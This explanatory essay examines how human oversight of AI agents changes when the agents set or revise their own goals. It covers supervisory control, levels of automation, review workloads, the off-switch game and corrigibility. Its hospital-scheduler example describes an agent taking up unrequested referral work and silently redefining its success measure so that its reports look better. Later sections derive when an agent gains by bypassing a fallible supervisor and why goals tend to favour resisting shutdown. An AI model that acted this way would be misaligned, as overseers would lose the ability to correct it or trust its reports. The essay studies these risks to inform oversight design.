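# How human oversight and teamwork change when AI systems set their own goals

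## What it means for an AI system to set its own goals

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do when they watch a system, judge what it does, and correct or stop it. For most of the field's history, they oversaw task-specific AI, meaning systems with one defined job. People chose both the job and the measure of success. For example, a program read postcodes off envelopes, and its owners counted the ones it misread. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company database, to pursue a goal over many steps. A person usually supplies the goal, but a few systems also produce goals that nobody assigned to them. People who supervise such a system have to track what goals it is pursuing as well as how well it performs.

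Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming*, use the term "open-ended agency" for a system's capacity to revise its actions, its outputs and even its objectives in ways that nobody can fully specify beforehand or verify afterwards. They derive three kinds of uncertainty from it, which mainly affect teamwork. Agents that revise their actions are ordinary products in 2026, while agents that revise their objectives are still mostly research projects, and the two make different demands on the people in charge.

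### One scheduler, four degrees

A hospital might use software to schedule its operating theatres. In its simplest form, the software has an assigned task, which is to fill the timetable by a rule that the theatre manager wrote. The rule puts urgent cases first, then the longest waits, and allows nothing after six in the evening. The manager can check any timetable against the rule line by line.

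Now the hospital replaces it with an agent and, instead of a rule, gives the agent the aim of reducing the number of operations cancelled on the day. The agent goes through old records, finds that many cancellations follow a missed blood test, and starts sending patients a reminder a week ahead. Sending reminders is a subgoal, an intermediate aim that serves the assigned one. Steps like this are self-chosen, because nobody told the agent to take them. The reminders may surprise the manager, who can still check whether they reduce cancellations, as with any other step.

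Some months later, the agent begins to work on referrals. It drafts letters asking family doctors to send certain patients to the hospital sooner. This may be a good thing to do, but it is a self-set goal, because nobody asked for it and the manager has no agreed measure for judging the letters.

Later still, the agent stops counting a cancellation as a failure if the patient gets a new date within two weeks, and it ranks its timetables by waiting time across the whole region. Its monthly report shows steady improvement by the new measure. The agent has revised its standing goals, so the manager no longer has the original target or the measure used to judge progress toward it.

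These four degrees (assigned task, self-chosen steps, self-set goals, revised standing goals) are a provisional division, and none of the literature below uses exactly this one. Here, words like "choose" and "aim" are shorthand for computation and do not imply intention or consciousness.

A self-chosen step can be hard to distinguish from a self-set goal. If the agent wrote to the family doctors because late referrals bring in patients too frail for surgery, whose operations the surgeons then cancel, sending the same letters would be a subgoal of the assigned goal. The manager can't tell which case it is from the letters alone and needs an accurate record of why the agent sent them.

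Most AI agents in 2026 choose their own steps but not their own goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, observe that the people operating today's agents mostly specify the goals, while the agents choose subgoals and plans, much as a passenger names the destination and a driverless car works out how to get there. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to pursue a high-level objective (their example is "make money") by breaking it into subgoals, without step-by-step instructions. None of the index's four tests of agency requires an agent to have goals of its own, so the index is not proof that all 30 lack them, but it gives a fair picture of what the market calls an agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026),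 which draws on 21 scholarly works, likewise lists as an attribute of agentic AI that engineers build it to pursue definite, if complex, goals.

According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026), AI agents for scientific discovery generate only subgoals within a task, such as which candidate solution to inspect next. They do not yet formulate the problem or propose the benchmark for scoring answers, even though several are labelled "open-ended" and scientific discovery is where one might most expect a machine to pick its own problems.

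### Where the goal comes from

Researchers who deliberately build goal-setting systems have a more exact vocabulary. Most of them work in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers usually write the reward function, which defines the goal. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) classifies learning agents by where their goals originate. An agent is extrinsic if the process that generates its goals lies outside it. It is autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if that process is fully internal. It is teachable if other agents, including people, can influence its internal process through instruction, demonstration or feedback.

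In the hospital, a scheduler that receives a new target from the manager every Monday is extrinsic. One that drafts its own targets is autotelic, and if it drops the referral work when the manager objects, it is also teachable. A supervisor would want to keep this teachability, but it can be shallow. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on a large language model (LLM, a system that learns from text to produce text) and had it propose its own tasks. When a user gave feedback, the agent adjusted its next task sensibly, but the adjustment soon wore off because the agent did not save the feedback to its long-term memory.

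A goal in this literature has two parts. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) writes them as $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. This definition makes the hospital's four degrees easier to distinguish. An agent that chooses its own steps changes its actions but neither part of the goal. An agent that takes up referrals has a new $z_g$ and needs a matching $R_g$. An agent that redefines a cancellation keeps $z_g$ but changes $R_g$, so the change is hard to see from outside.

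An autotelic agent repeatedly generates a goal, attempts it, judges the result, and stores what it learned, which shapes the next goal. In the version Colas and colleagues describe, each round can update the agent's skill at reaching goals, the goals it can choose from, how it chooses among them, and how it measures success. Simpler autotelic agents update fewer of these. The survey applies the name to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, even if engineers fixed the list of possible goals and the scoring in advance.

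*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, an agent that practises goals in a text-only kitchen with objects such as a knife and potatoes, and 143 possible actions. Each episode lasts 25 moves. In the first episode, the agent acts at random. For the next 4,000, it practises goals it has already reached by chance. After that, a language model, ChatGPT, receives a transcript of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has reached before, and combines two to four of them into a new goal. After the agent tries it, another instance of the language model reads the transcript and describes up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not it was trying to do them, so a failed attempt at one goal can teach the agent how to reach another. The language model also judges whether the agent reached its goal. The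 successes are stored in memory as training material.

The possible goals range from slicing a yellow potato to using all three types of potato in one dish. A language model proposed the goals and a language model judged the results. No engineer listed the goals or wrote rules for scoring them, so a human supervisor has no standard of their own to check the results against. The 2020 survey had already acknowledged that in an open-ended environment the space of possible behaviour may soon outgrow what the experimenter can handle, and it calls this "perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents".

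An AI system that sets its own goals does not necessarily set new ones. Sigaud and colleagues point out that an agent can generate goals indefinitely while drawing on the same small set. They call a process open-ended, relative to an observer, if at any moment it will still go on to produce something that observer considers new. An agent that counts to ten, then to eleven, then to twelve meets this test for a naive observer but not for a demanding one. Sigaud and colleagues therefore distinguish new goals within one space of goals from new spaces of goals. An AI scheduler that sets itself a target cancellation rate of five per cent, then four, then three stays in one space, and its manager can guess the next target. A scheduler that moves from cancellations to referrals to staff rotas keeps changing spaces.

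Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a simpler scale taken from a 1990 paper by Bernard Zeigler on intelligent control. At level 1 a system achieves set objectives, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. Other autonomy scales leave out this last step. A six-level scale for self-driving vehicles, for instance, has no level for a car that picks its own destination. But levels 1 and 3 are too broad. The scheduler with a fixed rule and the agent with a cancellation target can both be at level 1, since both achieve objectives that the hospital set. Level 3 includes both the agent that takes up referrals and the one that redefines success, though supervising them is very different. The manager can compare the referral letters with the existing aim and object to them, but once the agent has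 changed the aim, its own reports no longer show that anything is wrong.

That paper argues against building fully autonomous systems, which it defines as level 3 systems *without responsible human oversight*. The label therefore depends as much on the institution's oversight as on the system itself. The same scheduler would no longer be fully autonomous if the hospital began overseeing it responsibly.

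### Four properties that people run together

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change in its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Their work gives good reason to distinguish generality, autonomy and self-set goals, which discussions of advanced AI often treat as one quantity that rises with progress.

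Generality, the breadth of what an AI system can do, is different from setting its own goals, and either can exist without the other. Chai and Railton contrast generalist agents with specialists such as AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, at championship level. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at human level or above. That definition doesn't require the AI to choose its work. An AGI could run the theatre timetable, write the hospital's contracts and read its scans, all on instruction. The agent in the text kitchen, by contrast, sets its own goals but cannot leave the kitchen.

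Autonomy of action is the ability to carry on without a person's involvement. Staufer and colleagues grade it from 1, where the user directs everything, to 5, where the user only observes, and they put browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, at 4 or 5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, gives the user no way to take part once it has started on a request, but the request still comes from the user. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition". In an older sense, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. An agent could be highly autonomous in both senses and still have only goals that someone assigned.

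Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme has no separate scale for self-set goals. It puts them at the top level of goal complexity, where an agent can do everything required at the lower levels and can also "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way". This suggests that a machine must master elaborate plans before it can set its own goals. The kitchen agent is some evidence against that, since it sets its own goals with chains of only two to four subgoals, although one could reply that its goals are not unbounded. Even so, whether a goal is complex and whether anybody assigned it are separate questions, and old definitions of an agent already disagreed about the second. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table of definitions, an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda" according to one from 1997, and to meet its "design objectives" according to one from 1999.

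The last property is the easiest to miss, because training can leave a system with a goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose the scheduler learned from ten years of timetables in which senior surgeons always got the morning slots. It may keep reserving those slots for them at the expense of urgent cases, even though no rule requires this and the agent never set itself that goal. A trained-in goal is present from the first day and may never appear in a log, whereas a self-set goal arises during operation and, in agents built on language models, often takes the form of a sentence that a supervisor can log. Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments in which models appeared helpful while pursuing different goals, a risk they consider especially serious when the behaviour surfaces only after deployment. What a system learned in training will also influence the goals it later sets.

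### The designer behind every goal

An obvious objection to saying that machines set their own goals is that people built the machines. If the scheduler takes up referrals, it does so because a programmer gave it a goal-generating routine, someone prompted it to be helpful, or its training text featured many people who care about waiting lists. Those who build such systems accept this. Nachkov and colleagues write that there is "no absolute open-endedness" because an agent's goals stay within bounds set by its implementation or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), even if the prompt is as vague as an order to maximise its long-term creative impact. To get more abstract and creative goal descriptions from LMA3's language model, its designers replaced the eleven examples in a prompt.

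The objection is right about where an AI system's goals originate, but it also applies to animals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) holds that every autonomous system starts with goals set for it, by a programmer or, loosely speaking, by nature. It counts some of these systems as agents because they develop further goals while pursuing the given ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may go on to try the stone on every object it finds. Hunger explains why it started, but not which object it will try next. An observer who knows the type of agent can anticipate the range of its behaviour, but can only partly predict what an individual will do, because that also depends on the individual's own history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil did not think the language models of 2024 met this standard, because people still prescribed what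 and how they learned.

A more radical doubt is whether "having a goal" is a fact about a machine at all. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that it depends on the observer's commitments. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "its goal is 20 degrees". Behaviour alone cannot rule out such readings, since a reward function that gives zero reward for everything is consistent with anything a system does. The observer also has to decide where the system ends. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, begins each training episode by selecting how to weigh two kinds of reward. Its designers presented that selection as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues redraw the boundary to include it, which makes Agent57 autotelic even though its code is unchanged.

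This is awkward for the theory of agency but less of a problem for a supervisor, whose job determines the frame. Abel and colleagues mention a common test, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of how useful it is to explain a system in terms of a goal. For the theatre manager, an explanation is useful if it helps predict what the agent will do. Could the manager have foreseen from the assigned goal and the instructions that the agent would take up referrals? If the instructions were to "improve care", the manager can easily trace the referral letters back to them in hindsight but could not have used them to predict the letters.

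The source of a goal does not fully determine how predictable it is. When Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and a leap-year checker. These are common exercises in its training data, and anyone who knew that data might have guessed them. (Other experiments give agents no task, and *Is this machine playing?* (2026) does not even prompt them to generate one.) An assigned goal, if it is vague enough, can produce more surprising results than those three programs. The ultimate source of a goal still matters to a court assigning liability, but the person on duty needs to know whether the next goal is foreseeable.

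The theatre manager needs situation awareness, a term from human factors (also called ergonomics), the study of how people perform with machines and within organisations. The engineer Mica Endsley described it in 1995 as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. With a log of every letter to every family doctor, the manager can perceive what is happening. To understand the letters, the manager has to know that they serve a new goal. To anticipate what comes next, the manager needs some idea of what the agent will take up after referrals, and can no longer get that from the cancellation target.

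## Theory of oversight: what a supervisor needs, and what a changing goal takes away

Engineers were working on a version of the theatre manager's problem long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. No robot of the time could do such work alone, so a person planned and made the decisions while a computer handled the details. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The theory of supervisory control explains well why supervising a machine is hard, but it assumes that the supervisor knows what the machine is supposed to achieve.

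### Supervisory control

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares supervisory control to managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer has its own sensors and motors and responds to new information on its own. The person sets it up, adjusts it now and then, and reads its reports. In one of the paper's simplest examples, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses a button to reopen the closing doors.

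The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Planning includes setting subgoals, but only "relative to the given task goals", which come from outside the cycle. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that such a system can never run entirely by itself, because the human supervisor has to be able to set subgoals. Ordinary agents in 2026 already do part of the planning by setting subgoals themselves. If an agent also sets its own goals, the other steps change too. In the table below, the middle column follows Sheridan and Hennessy, and the last column extends their cycle to an agent that can change its goal.

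| Step | The goal is fixed | The agent may change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Choose subgoals that serve the task | Decide which goals the agent may take up |
| Instruct | Give the task and its limits | Set limits that also cover goals nobody has thought of yet |
| Monitor | Compare results with the target | Check whether the target is still the same |
| Intervene | Bring the system back to the target | Decide whether to restore the old target or accept the new one |
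| Learn | Improve the instructions | Work out what kinds of goal the agent tends to adopt |

A changing goal weakens monitoring most. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a disturbance as a discrepancy between the system's state and an acceptable target state, and they look for the reason for any decision one level up the hierarchy. In the hospital, the reason for "send a blood-test reminder" is "reduce cancellations", a goal the manager wrote. The reason for "write to the family doctors" is either missing or written by the agent, so nobody can call the letters a mistake or a success until the hospital decides what it wants from referrals.

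Trust has the same weakness. Sheridan and Hennessy divide it into how well the operator can predict the consequences of an action and how desirable those consequences are. An operator who distrusts a system spends extra time checking it, and past some point would rather do the job by hand. A year of good timetables gives the manager reason to trust the agent with timetables but little reason to trust it with referrals, even though the agent, the screen and the style of its reports have not changed.

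### Levels and stages of automation

A supervisor also needs to know how much the machine may do without asking. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a version in which the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

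A single number is too crude to describe a whole system, so Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. This is a practical way to describe how work is divided. For example, the hospital's agent might collect patient records and predict cancellations at a high level of automation, but need approval before it moves anyone's operation.

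None of the four stages covers choosing the goal. An agent that invents a new goal every morning but waits for permission before acting is only at level 5. Goal selection could be added as a fifth stage and rated on the same scale. The hospital might then let the agent adopt a goal only with the manager's approval, or unless the manager objects within a day. This would settle how much say the manager has, but the manager would still need some basis for approving or rejecting a goal.

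Critics also complain that the scales lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable, as the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports. Defenders, including Mica Endsley, reply that the levels can change during operation and that designers have to decide who does what anyway. The few studies comparing adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level, with adaptable automation, in which the operator does, have generally favoured the adaptable kind. Both critics and defenders are arguing about how to divide work on a known function.

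The same chapter describes "goal-based control", in which the operator supplies only high-level goals. This comes closest to how people use agents now. It could reduce the operator's workload, but the National Academies warn that it may also reduce situation awareness and make people less likely to notice when they need to step in.

### The ironies of automation

Even if the agent never changes its goal and schedules well for two years, the manager's position gets worse, for reasons that Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, worked out from process plants and aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

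Taking over requires practice. When experienced operators change the setting of a process, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a beginner's output swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people acquire it by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would never have.

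Taking over also requires context. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act within a minute of an alarm has no time for this. The alarm also means something is wrong, so the job probably calls for unusual actions and more than ordinary skill. A theatre manager who last built a timetable two years ago would face both problems if the agent failed one morning with forty patients already in the building.

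Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. A classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

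Later research supports much of this. The National Academies summarize it with Endsley's "automation conundrum", the finding that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to when they must take over. Experiments on people who review AI output have since measured similar failures. In the simulations behind much of this research, person and machine worked towards common goals. But the loss of practice and context should also occur with agents that set their own goals, because it depends on what the person has stopped doing, regardless of where the goal came from.

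Bainbridge's remedies carry over less well because they all need a target. They include displaying target values beside actual ones, adding alarms, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious. When the hospital's agent redefines a cancellation, no alarm sounds, because nothing has failed by its new measure.

Bainbridge also saw a problem with supervising a machine that is better at the job than its supervisor. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". But the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear whose decision should stand when they disagree. Bainbridge calls the supervisor's task impossible. With a fixed goal, the supervisor can often wait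 for the result instead. For example, the manager and the agent can settle an argument at the end of the month by counting cancelled operations. This does not work for a self-set goal, because nobody has agreed what to count.

### Delegating an intention

*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) applies this tradition to AI agents. In task automation, a person gives direct commands, whereas in what the paper calls intentionality automation, the person states an outcome and some constraints, and the agent interprets these, sets subgoals and carries them out. The supervisor then has to monitor intent as well as execution, which Simões-Marques argues transforms the mental work without reducing it.

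Two gaps follow. The "open-loop gap" is a lack of continuous feedback about the agent's state, reasoning and actions. An agent may make hundreds of decisions before showing anyone a result. Simões-Marques gives the example of a medical agent that misreads a laboratory result and changes how often staff monitor a patient. If the agent doesn't show its reasoning, staff may not notice the error until the patient is seriously harmed. The "metacognitive gap" is the difference between how well people think they understand and control such a system and how well they actually do. Fluent output widens this gap because an agent that writes confidently seems competent even when it is unsure.

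Simões-Marques proposes to close both gaps with ecological interface design, a method from the early 1990s for high-risk settings such as nuclear plants. The supervisor would see a four-level map instead of a progress bar, with the human purpose at the top, followed by the agent's plan, the tools it is using, and the data and code. The agent would also stop at checkpoints and present its interpretation of the subgoals for approval before acting. The proposal is sensible, but Simões-Marques reports no trial of it with supervisors, and the source for the checkpoints is an article by a design agency.

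The proposal also concerns subgoals. The top of the map holds "high-level human intent", and everything below is meant to show how the agent serves it. A checkpoint would have shown the manager the blood-test reminders before they went out, and the referral letters too if the agent had submitted them. The manager could then have asked which purpose the letters served. But if the agent has rewritten the purpose at the top, the map can be accurate at every lower level and still lead the manager to approve the wrong thing. Keeping the human's original wording on the screen, where the agent cannot edit it, would help.

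### A hundred minutes of review per hour

Checkpoints take time, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose the hospital's agent takes 600 actions an hour, such as sending messages, booking theatres and updating records, and a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each:

$$600 \times 10\ \text{seconds} = 6{,}000\ \text{seconds} = 100\ \text{minutes}.$$

Each hour of operation creates 100 minutes of review work. One reviewer working without pause can check 360 actions an hour, so the backlog grows by 240 actions every hour. Two reviewers could keep up if they did almost nothing else. If the half-hour limit on vigilance also applies when nearly all the actions are fine, they would soon be approving actions without reading them.

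The hospital could review a random tenth of the actions, which takes 10 minutes. If $n$ of the hour's actions are harmful, the chance that at least one is in the sample is about $1 - 0.9^n$. This chance is 65 per cent for ten harmful actions but only 10 per cent for one. Sampling can therefore quickly estimate how often the agent makes routine errors, but it is unreliable for stopping a rare disaster.

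Sampling can pick up actions that result from a changed goal without revealing the change. If 30 of the 600 actions are referral letters that nobody asked for, the sample will include at least one about 96 per cent of the time. The reviewer then reads a polite, accurate letter to a family doctor and passes it, because nothing in a single letter shows that it was unrequested. A reviewer who groups the sampled actions by purpose is more likely to notice the change than one who marks each action right or wrong.

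The hospital could instead review only goals. If the 600 actions serve six goals and each goal takes two minutes to consider, the review would take 12 minutes, and the referral work would appear on the list as soon as the agent took it up. But the reviewer would miss a reminder that went to the wrong patient, because its goal was fine. The reviewer would also miss the redefined cancellation unless the agent had to submit its measure of success with each goal. The list is also only as accurate as the agent's account of what it is doing.

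Doing both takes 22 minutes and leaves 540 actions unread. Two minutes per goal is also an optimistic estimate. A supervisor may be able to check a booking against a rule in ten seconds, but a committee could need a month to decide whether a hospital should influence referrals across a region.

### The off-switch game

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the agent stopped and asked whenever its action might be unwelcome. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine has a reason to do so. Their model has one robot, one human and one proposed action. The robot moves first. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

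The action is worth $U$ to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to get the human as much value as possible, but it does not know $U$ and has only a probability distribution over it. Acting at once gives an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[U]$. If the human knows $U$ and chooses rationally, waiting gives $U$ whenever $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The comparison is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

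On the left, the human decides after seeing the action's actual value and blocks it if it is bad. On the right, the robot decides once, using its average estimate of that value. The two sides are equal only if the robot is already sure whether the action is good or bad. Otherwise, the robot does strictly better by leaving the switch alone.

Suppose the hospital's agent is considering whether to take up referrals. It puts a probability of 0.8 on the hospital welcoming this, with $U = +10$, and 0.2 on its swamping the clinics, with $U = -20$. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

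$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4.$$

If the agent asks a manager who always judges correctly, the manager approves the action in the good case and refuses it in the bad one, so the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. This is 4 more than the expected value of acting without asking, even though the agent would usually have been right.

Managers make mistakes. If this one errs in either direction with probability $e$, the good case yields 10 only when the manager correctly approves, and the bad case yields −20 whenever the manager wrongly approves:

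$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.2 \times (-20) \times e = 8 - 12e.$$

This exceeds 4 only if $e$ is below 1/3. An agent that works for the hospital's benefit therefore has a reason to bypass a manager who is wrong more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger an off switch.

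The threshold also falls as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to the good case, asking the manager is worthwhile only if the manager's error rate is below about 10 per cent. At 0.99, the limit is about 2 per cent. The limit falls even though the manager is just as reliable as before, and the agent's confidence may be misplaced.

A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. For a normally distributed belief about $U$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that the incentive to wait is

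$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person's decisions track the action's value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person interrupted at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

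### A machine that is sure of its goal

If the agent is certain that $U = +10$, acting yields 10. Asking a perfect judge also yields 10, and asking a fallible one yields $10(1-e)$. If it is certain that $U = -20$, switching itself off yields 0, and asking yields 0 at best. When the agent is certain, deferring to the human can't improve the outcome and can easily make it worse. It matters little to this calculation whether the agent's certainty is justified.

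In the game, $U$ is the value *to the human*, and the manager's refusal is evidence about it. The more important case for self-set goals is an agent that pursues referrals for their own sake and computes its own score. The manager's refusal carries no information about that score. If going ahead is worth 10 by the agent's measure and the manager approves with probability $q$, asking yields $10q$, which is never more than 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by replacing the human with a random event, which leaves the robot with no positive reason to wait.

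So whether a self-set goal threatens oversight depends on what higher goal, if any, it serves. If an agent invents the referral project as a guess about what the hospital would value, the game applies to the new goal as it does to any other action, and the agent has a reason to ask before starting. If the agent pursues the project as an end in itself, it has no such reason.

Uncertainty about facts is not a full substitute for uncertainty about the goal. An agent with a fixed goal of its own may still ask the manager which clinics are open, because the answer helps it reach that goal, but it gains nothing by accepting a refusal.

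Designers can't just make a machine as uncertain as possible, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants delivers less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An agent that can set its own goals has a very large number of them. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$. If other sources were available, a robot might disable the off switch, find out more, and then decide without the human.

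### Corrigibility and the argument about shutdown

A system is corrigible if it accepts being corrected, redirected or switched off. The term comes from *Corrigibility* (2015) by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked how to add an off switch to a machine that maximizes a given utility function. If the machine scores less when it is off, it gains by protecting itself from the switch. If it scores more, it gains by getting someone to press it. One repair is to adjust the scores so that both outcomes score the same. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the result, this makes the machine indifferent at best. An indifferent machine has no reason to disable the switch or to keep it working. The adjustment also depends on the current goal's scores, so an agent that adopts a new goal would need a new adjustment.

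This work rests on an argument that Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and Stuart Russell summarized as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that chooses whichever action best achieves its goal will usually achieve less if it is switched off. If it can influence whether anyone switches it off, then preventing this is a useful subgoal, even if the machine has no fear of death or survival instinct. Because the argument depends little on what the goal is, it applies to most goals, including ones the machine set for itself. A manager who knows nothing about the agent's next goal could still predict that avoiding shutdown would probably help achieve it.

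The argument that a machine will resist shutdown derives self-preservation from the machine's goal, so it doesn't assume that somebody programs the machine to preserve itself. Some people have objected that such programming would be necessary, but other objections are stronger.

"Most goals" here means most of the goals one could write down, and neither engineers nor language models choose among those at random. Once Nachkov and colleagues' agent has saved the calculator it chose to write, shutting it down does not interfere with that goal. The argument applies more strongly to goals that are never finished, such as reducing waiting times across a region, and to goals that nobody else will pursue if the machine stops. How often agents will adopt such goals depends on how people train them and can't be inferred from the shutdown argument alone.

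A goal can also come with limits that nobody has spelled out. A hospital porter who goes to fetch a wheelchair does not lock the ward doors to make sure of getting one. If the last wheelchair has gone, the porter gives up or asks a nurse. Many of people's everyday goals apply only in ordinary circumstances, and training on human instructions might produce machines whose goals are limited in the same way. But when developers reward an agent for finishing difficult tasks, they put some pressure on it to treat obstacles as things to get round, and theory does not settle which habit will dominate.

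The argument also assumes that the agent's goal doesn't change. If the agent expects to replace its goal next week, staying on after that does less to advance its current goal. The usual reply is that a machine would resist a change of goal for the same reason it resists shutdown. That reply fits an ideal maximizer better than it fits the agent in the hospital, which changed its standing goal without outside pressure.

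A conditional claim survives these objections. An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if it plans ahead, understands that people can stop it, can do something to prevent that, and has a goal that no one else will pursue. Supervisors can check several of these conditions without knowing the goal. The simplest check is whether the agent has any access to the mechanism that halts it.

### When the machine knows more than the supervisor

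In the original game, the human has all the information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a robot that fully shares the human's interests. In this version, the robot should still sometimes act without asking.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

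| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because +3 and −5 average less than zero, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. The expected value is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code yields +3 or −1, the person with version 2.0 accepts new code for +5, and the person with version 1.0 refuses it and avoids the crash. The expected value is $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. Skipping the question for old code is best here because old code never does much harm, and because the person can then infer from a question that the code is new.

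The machine can always defer without losing anything if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can mean that the machine should defer less. In a second version of the game, the person has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask every time. If the person can see the full number, the assistant does best to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The extra information allows a better division of labour, which in this case involves fewer questions, and raises the expected value from 1 to 4/3. The effect also appears when the person infers nothing from the machine's decision to ask, so it doesn't depend on signalling.

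These proofs show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The model also covers only one decision and assumes no penalty for using human attention. Garber and colleagues note that earlier work found the second assumption necessary for the original game's main results. The referral example shows why. If the manager errs 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 6.8 and acting is worth 4, so the agent should act alone if the penalty for using the manager's time exceeds 2.8 on the same scale. At 600 actions an hour, asking each time would take up much of the manager's time.

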